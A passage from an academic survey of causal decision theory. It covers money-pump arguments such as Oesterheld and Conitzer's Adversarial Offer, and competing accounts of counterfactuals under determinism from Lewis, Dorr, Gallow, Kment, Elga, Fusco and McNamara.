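Another limit remains, whatever the size of the stakes. The trader profits only if you are unsure whether you will bet and regard your betting as evidence about the coin. Suppose you calculate that the bet is worth $25 and become certain that you will take it for that reason. Your credence in heads given that you bet is then the same as your credence in heads, 0.5, and you would pay nothing for the ticket. Suppose instead that you become certain because you notice yourself warming to the bookmaker. Your credence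 in heads is then only 0.25, and every causal rule agrees that the bet is worth −$12.50. The gap closes in both cases. The bookmaker's coin can therefore be used against people who are unsure what they will do, but not against an agent who follows causal decision theory and knows that she does. Death in Damascus is harder to dismiss, because the theory's advice keeps that agent uncertain about what she will do.

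### What the price of a ticket measures

The trades may also not support Demski's conclusion. The trader's ticket is void if you decline. If he instead sold you one that he settled by lifting the cup whether or not you bet, you would value it at $0 at both steps, since heads and tails would each have probability 0.5 at both, and he could not profit. So the loss depends on the clause that cancels the ticket. A ticket with that clause pays out only if you bet, so its fair price reflects your credence in heads given that you bet. By the collapse result, this is also your credence in "if I bet, I would win" given that you bet. You should pay that price even if your credence in the counterfactual is 0.5 before you act.

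Fusco illustrates the same difference with two coins of equal but unknown bias. A ticket pays $1 if both land heads, pays nothing if only the first does, and refunds your money if the first lands tails. The right price for the ticket is 82 cents if you are about to toss the first coin, but 50 cents if you are about to place it heads up by hand, because placing it tells you nothing about the bias.

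This answers the charge that a causal theorist has the wrong credence in the counterfactual, but it does not justify the sale. If you had chosen to bet before considering the trader's offer, you would have valued the ticket at 0.75 × $75 − 0.25 × $75, or $37.50, and refused to sell it for $5. A causal theorist has to say that selling at that price was reasonable while you were choosing but would have been foolish a moment later, although you received no news in between.

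In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski treats counterfactuals as distinct from conditional credences. The two should have the same values in real situations but may differ in some hypothetical ones.

### The seller with two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a case, Adversarial Offer, in which a self-aware agent loses too. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he knows this. Given that he buys a box, the probability that it holds money is 0.25, so he expects to lose 25 cents.

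Under causal decision theory, he should still buy a box. Let p₀ be his credence that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, and p₁ and p₂ his credences that she predicted the first and the second box. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. Once he has paid, his credence that his box holds money falls to 0.25, as the collapse result requires.

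The 50 cents is an average over two cases. Suppose he is equally likely to buy either box, and that when the seller is wrong she has predicted he would buy the other one. If he is going to buy the first box, it is worth −$0.25. If he is going to buy the second, the first is probably full and is worth 0.75 × $3 − $1, or $1.25. The theory is right about what each box would get him, but the average for the first box is positive only because it includes the case in which he doesn't buy that box.

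In a longer version, the buyer loses for certain:

- On Sunday the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes.
- On Monday she offers not to present them at all if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows all the rules, and he knows that he will buy a box if he faces the choice, though perhaps not which one.
- On Tuesday, if he did not pay, he faces Adversarial Offer.

On Monday he can predict the coming purchase, and he expects it to lose him 25 cents. This prediction leads him to pay the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an evidential theorist would also pay on Monday if she knew she would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday, so the problem is the theory's advice on Tuesday.

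The seller can profit even if the buyer is hard to predict, because she needs very little accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about a cent per sale. A coin toss that she cannot predict would defeat her, but she could respond by emptying the boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss one. He would then lose by tossing, so he would go back to choosing for himself.

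### Does a sure loss show a mistake?

Causal theorists can say that the payment on Monday is sensible, like giving a friend your wallet before an evening at the casino. Schwarz argues more generally in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that you control only your present choice and should treat your future choices like those of another person. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may each choose as well as they can and still do worse together than they might have. Similarly, a sequence of choices can be bad even if no single choice in it is.

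Oesterheld and Conitzer think this goes too far. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist will pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor examines her, but not afterwards, because the examination ends her influence on the prediction. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only change is that the purchase has become the buyer's present choice. A causal theorist regards that as a real change, and the defence is consistent. But it justifies only Monday's decision, and Tuesday's choice loses money on average by itself.

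Whether some alleged Dutch books succeed depends on the version of causal decision theory. In one of Ahmed's, pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would press it and gains you $1 if she did not. You may then bet that she was right, winning 50 cents or losing $1.50. If you press and then bet, you lose 50 cents whatever she predicted. Ahmed argues that causal decision theory requires you to press and bet if you are more than 50% confident that she foresaw you pressing. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that your confidence should not stay above 50%. If you settle on not pressing, you will expect her to have foreseen that, so you will expect to win 50 cents by betting and have no reason to change your mind. On his preferred version of the theory, you should choose the best option that is stable in this way, so you never face the sure loss. This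 rule doesn't help with the two boxes, because whichever box the buyer settles on, the other looks better, and if he settles on neither, both look good.

Evidential theorists can lose out too. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory, and argues that for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every case, since someone could always reward people just for following a rival. They reply that their buyer's loss is voluntary, because he could have declined to buy and kept his money. This makes their objection to causal decision theory stronger than the usual one from Newcomb's problem, where even the poorer agent gets $1,000.

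The complaint is about how the buyer uses his credences, and he can answer it without changing what he thinks each box would get him. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might use several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy neither box, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would no longer maximise expected utility with a single set of credences, which every proposal about counterfactual probability discussed so far assumed he would do.

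## Acts and events already settled by the past

Every proposal so far assumes that you might bet and might decline. But suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that two worlds with the same laws are either alike at every moment or different at every moment. Then the laws and the state of the world long before your birth together settle whether you bet. If you are going to decline, the chance that you bet is already 0 when you choose.

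This makes Foreknown Loss easier in one respect. The coin's chance of landing heads is also 1 or 0 before anyone tosses it (Phillips suspects that most people tacitly picture coins this way), so the late toss no longer differs from the early one. But to value the bet at TN, someone who uses ordinary chances needs the chance of heads given that you bet, which is undefined because the chance that you bet is 0. Mathematicians can extend conditional probability to such cases, but only by choosing values that the chances do not determine.

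Strong centring does not help, because it applies only to worlds where you perform the act. Lewis's formula, as written, has a similar gap, because a dependency hypothesis that includes the whole past and the laws rules out every act but one.

### What cannot all stay the same

Your bet seems to influence neither the past nor the laws. Take a deterministic world where you decline, and let H describe its whole past and L its laws. By Causal Independence, when we suppose that you bet, all of this world's probability goes to worlds where H is true and all of it goes to worlds where L is true, so all of it goes to worlds where both are true. But H and L together entail that you decline, so you bet in none of those worlds, and no imaging function can meet these requirements. Causal Independence worked for Foreknown Loss because HB, HN, TB and TN leave out the laws and the details of the past.

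Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the conflict as a puzzle about counterfactuals. In a deterministic world, each of these claims is plausible:

- If you had chosen differently, there would have been no violation of the laws.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.
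- If two things would both have been true on some supposition, whatever they jointly entail would also have been true.

The laws and the initial conditions together entail everything that actually happens. So if neither would have been different, nothing else would have been different either, including the agent's choice. An agent can hardly accept this, because all her options would then have the same value.

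On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where you choose differently match the actual world until shortly before the act. A small breach of the actual laws, which he calls a miracle, then brings the act about, and afterwards events follow the laws again. So when you evaluate betting, the probability of a world where you decline is moved to worlds with nearly the same past and a small miracle just before you bet. Causal models do something similar when they cut an act off from its usual causes.

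Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ, so the probability goes to worlds that obey the same laws perfectly but differ from the original world all the way back to their initial conditions. These differences can be microscopic, too small for historians to detect.

For most bets it doesn't matter whether Lewis or Dorr is right. A coin already under a cup shows the same side on either account, so a bet on it has the same value. Both accounts sound odd, though. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, the law would have had an exception and his career would have been devoted to a mistake, whereas on Dorr's account the early universe would have been different.

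### A bet you seem sure to lose

Arif Ahmed devised bets in which this oddity would lose you money. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* works through one of them with the following payoffs. You are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that you would keep your arm down.

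| Act | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, P was false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, P was true and you win $1. The other two payoffs never occur. An evidential theorist conditions on each act, calculates expected payoffs of −$1 for raising her arm and $1 for keeping it down, and so keeps it down.

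With Lewis's small miracle, yesterday's state is the same whichever act we suppose, so P is too. If p is your credence in P, the acts are worth

raising: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1,

keeping it down: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10.

Raising your arm is better by $9 whatever p is. As you become certain you will raise it, p falls to 0, and you think keeping it down would have cost you $10. So the advice to raise it is stable, unlike the advice in the time traveller's game, and everyone who follows it loses a dollar. Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not making that very bet.

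Some causal theorists may accept the loss. In a passage that McNamara quotes, Adam Elga observes that the argument for raising your arm is the same as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. You cannot influence the past, and you do better by raising your arm whatever the past was like. The cases differ, however, because a person who takes both boxes may still find the million if the predictor is fallible, whereas anyone who raises her arm knows that she cannot win the $10.

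The result in Ahmed's bet on the laws is harder to accept. Suppose you are 99% confident of a deterministic theory L. One option pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if L is false. If L is true and you bet on it, then on Lewis's account a bet against it would have required a miracle, so L would have been false and you would have won. Suppose also that you are equally likely to choose either option, whether or not L is true, and that if L is false it would have been false whatever you did. Betting on L then wins only where L is true and you actually bet on it, which has probability 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495. Betting against L would win in all those cases and also wherever L is false, which gives a probability of 0.505. A decision theory that uses these probabilities therefore favors betting against L, even though you are 99% confident that L is true.

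Dorr's account gets both bets right, because the laws stay the same and the past varies. But it fails in another betting case, which Gallow adapts from Ahmed. You are certain that the universe began in condition c. Bet *a* pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't, while bet *b* pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. If you take *a*, you get $10, but if you had taken *b*, the initial conditions would have been different and you would have got $11. If you take *b*, you get $1, and *a* would have got you nothing. Causal decision theory therefore recommends *b*, although everyone who takes it ends up $9 worse off than those who take *a*. Lewis's account leads to the same bad recommendation if the bets are about whether there will ever be a miracle.

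Dorr has suggested that such situations are too far-fetched for our judgements about them to be reliable. That is plausible for a bet on the exact initial conditions of the universe, which nobody could know. It would be a weaker defence of Lewis's account for bets on scientific theories, since people do make such bets.

### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Elga published a formal version of the problem in 2022, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates. You are highly confident of a deterministic theory D. Let H now say that the initial conditions were of a kind that, given D, leads you to raise your hand. There are two decision problems:

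- In the bet on D, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false.
- In the Newcomb problem, you get a large sum m if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum t if you do not raise your hand.

Elga thinks you should raise your hand in the bet on D. A causal theorist also thinks you should not raise it in the Newcomb problem, where you cannot influence H. The table shows the probabilities when you suppose each act. Some entries are zero because D and H together rule out keeping your hand down, and D without H rules out raising it.

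| Supposed act | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | 0 | b | the rest |
| Do not raise it | 0 | the rest | d | f |

Raising your hand is better in the bet on D only if a is greater than d + f. In the Newcomb problem, raising it is worth m(a + b) and not raising it is worth md + t. Not raising it is better for every t, however small, only if a + b is at most d. But if a is greater than d + f, then a + b is greater than d, so no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

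The proof applies to any method of supposing an act that assigns zero probability to impossible combinations. Conditioning gives the right answer for the bet on D, but not the causal theorist's verdict in the Newcomb problem. Lewis's small miracle gives the causal verdict but the wrong answer for the bet. Dorr's changed past gives the right answer for the bet, but it makes H depend on what you do, so it also fails to give the causal verdict in this Newcomb problem.

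Fusco replies that an agent can start both problems with the same credences but have different ones by the time she acts. What she stands to win affects what she expects to do, which affects what she thinks the laws have predicted. In Fusco's example, a predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw you staying there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw you taking the bus. If you are 75% confident that she foresaw you staying, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so on Skyrms's account of deliberation you become surer that you will stay. Another predictor pays $20 into your bank account if she foresaw you staying, and you can collect a further $5 by going to Secaucus. Here going is better by $5 whatever she foresaw, so you become surer that you will go. Elga's proof assumes the same credences in both problems, and Fusco argues that a causal theorist need not accept this.

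A change of credences alone cannot solve Elga's problem. If your act does not influence the past, supposing either act should leave H with the same probability, so a + b equals d. Then a cannot be greater than d + f, and raising your hand never looks better in the bet on D, however your credences have changed. To get the right answer there, you must let the past vary with your act, although you hold it fixed in the Newcomb problem. Fusco's theory permits this because she remains neutral about whether the past or the laws would have been different. The solution comes from using different rules of supposition in the two problems, and the account of deliberation contributes little to it.

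### Separate models for the laws and the past

Gallow wants to say both that there would have been no miracle and that the initial conditions would have been the same, so he rejects the principle that whatever these two claims jointly entail would also have been true.

Gallow evaluates each bet with a causal model that has only a few variables. For the bet on miracles, these are which bet you take, whether there is a miracle, and how much you win. Your choice has no influence on miracles, so when we set it to *b* there is still no miracle. Bet *b* would get you $1 and *a* would get you $10, so you should take *a*. A model with the initial conditions in place of miracles leads to the same choice in the other bet. No correct model contains all of these variables, because Gallow requires that every combination of its variables' values be possible, and the laws and initial conditions together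 determine your choice.

This considerably changes the framework of the earlier sections. An imaging function gives a probability to every complete world, so if it makes two propositions certain, it also makes everything they jointly entail certain. Gallow's values for the two bets therefore cannot both come from one such function. Each decision needs its own set of coarse worlds, which specify either the laws or the initial conditions, but not both.

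In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz objects that Gallow's theory leaves some bets without a value. Suppose one deal pays you $1 if there is no miracle and costs you $1 if there is, and another has the same terms for a change in the initial conditions. On Gallow's theory, you should accept each deal. But no correct model covers a single contract that combines them, so the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept it. It is hard to see how you could be required to accept both deals but not the contract.

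Schwarz also shows that weaker variables can bring back the dependence between your act and the past. Suppose the laws contain a number that is actually 1 but could have been 0. Given the initial conditions, if the number is 1, some event happens and you later decline to bet that it never happened. If the number is 0, the event never happens and you make the bet. A model may include a variable for whether the laws have this general form and another for the initial conditions, since together they do not settle your choice. But if we hold both fixed and suppose that you bet, the number must be 0, so the model implies that if you had bet against the event, it would never have happened.

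A further objection concerns Gallow's claim that miracles do not depend on your choice. On Lewis's picture, the closest worlds where you choose differently contain a miracle, and the actual world does not. Gallow answers that we must also consider other ways of making your actual choice, which would need miracles too. Schwarz sees no independent reason to count those worlds as close to the actual world as it is to itself. He adds that a sufficiently precise description of the choice might leave only one way of making it. Gallow replies that nobody has such a precise act among her options, so the problem need not affect decision theory. This reply is fair, but the single contract is an ordinary option, and Gallow still needs a way to value it.

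### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment holds the past and the laws fixed together. He calls a fact unaffected if your decision does not causally influence it, which covers the past, the laws and independent events still to come. You should evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. If ◇A is this assumption, then

U(A) = Σ_O C(A □→ O | ◇A) V(O).

Kment first conditions on ◇A, which removes the worlds where the past and the laws rule out A and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Kment then images on A, which moves each remaining world's probability to worlds where A is true. Because A is possible in every remaining world, the probability can go to worlds that share all the facts A doesn't affect. Lewis and Dorr don't remove the deterministic worlds where you decline, but move their probability to worlds where A is true.

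His reason is that you should defer to an adviser who knows all the unaffected facts. If those facts rule out an act, she can't assign it a value, so you should consider only what she would say if the act were possible. In the bet on P, the only worlds where you could raise your arm are those where you do, so raising it is worth −$1. Keeping it down is worth $1 for the same reason.

If you are certain that the past and the laws settle your act, Kment's rule always agrees with evidential decision theory. If you are certain that they leave it open, the rule agrees with causal decision theory. If you are unsure which is true, it averages the two. Someone who is certain of determinism should therefore value the friendly bookmaker's bet at −$12.50 and should take Lefty in No Difference.

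This drawback is clearest in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that your choice is open, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are certain that the past and the laws settle your choice, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The difference between the options is much larger in the second case, so even a small credence in determinism can change which is better. If you are equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not determinism is true, then by Kment's formula, taking one box is better once your credence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%. A causal theorist who adopts the formula can keep recommending both boxes only if she is almost certain that determinism is false.

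Kment also considers the objection that too much depends on whether the past makes your choice certain or merely 99.99% probable. He replies that your credence in a full box, given that taking one box is possible, jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 when you become certain of determinism, so the jump in value should not surprise us. This explains the jump in value, but anyone who finds that jump implausible will probably object to the jump in credence too.

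He has good objections to two less drastic repairs. Sandgren and Williamson would ignore any outcome that you are certain an act could produce only by breaking a law. This gives the right advice about the original bet on P. But suppose someone yesterday tossed a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. Raising your arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without breaking a law, so they would ignore no outcomes. On their theory, raising your arm is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down is worth 0.6p. Yet under determinism, people win with probability 0.4 if they raise their arms and 0.6 if they keep them down.

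Joyce suggests that if determinism is true you face no real choice, so you should evaluate your options as if it were false. Kment imagines that you are very confident that determinism is true and can bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it wins $1 if it is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. By Joyce's reasoning, you should bet against it to win the $1.

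### Letting the context decide

McNamara keeps the formula of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, but argues that what we hold fixed depends on which questions matter in the context. Counterfactuals outside decision theory vary in the same way. We can say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are thinking of modern military technology or his own.

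McNamara represents a question as a division of the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. The closest world where you perform an act must be in the same group as the world you start from. For Morgenbesser's coin, the question is how it landed, so the probability of a world where it landed heads moves to another heads world. When someone offers you a bet on a theory L, the question is whether L is true. Holding the answer fixed makes the bet on L worth 99 cents and the bet against it worth 1 cent. A contextualist can also answer Elga by holding D fixed in one problem and H in the other, which Elga thought worth exploring.

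McNamara argues that the theory also gives the right advice about bets on the past, but that advice depends heavily on which question we choose. In the arm-raising bet, the payoffs depend only on P, so whether P is true seems an obvious question. If we hold its answer fixed, raising your arm is again better by $9. To reach the other verdict, we must hold the laws fixed and let what happened yesterday vary. A contextualist therefore needs a reason for preferring the question about the laws that doesn't just come from knowing which bet loses.

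Combining the two problems is also difficult. Fusco points out that if you face both of Elga's problems at once, and the prize in the bet on D is worth more than t, neither act is better in every state. A causal theorist can then recommend either act without giving up her view of Newcomb's problem. But the payoffs depend on both D and H, and if both questions matter, then for a world where D and H are true, no world can receive its probability when you suppose that your hand stays down.
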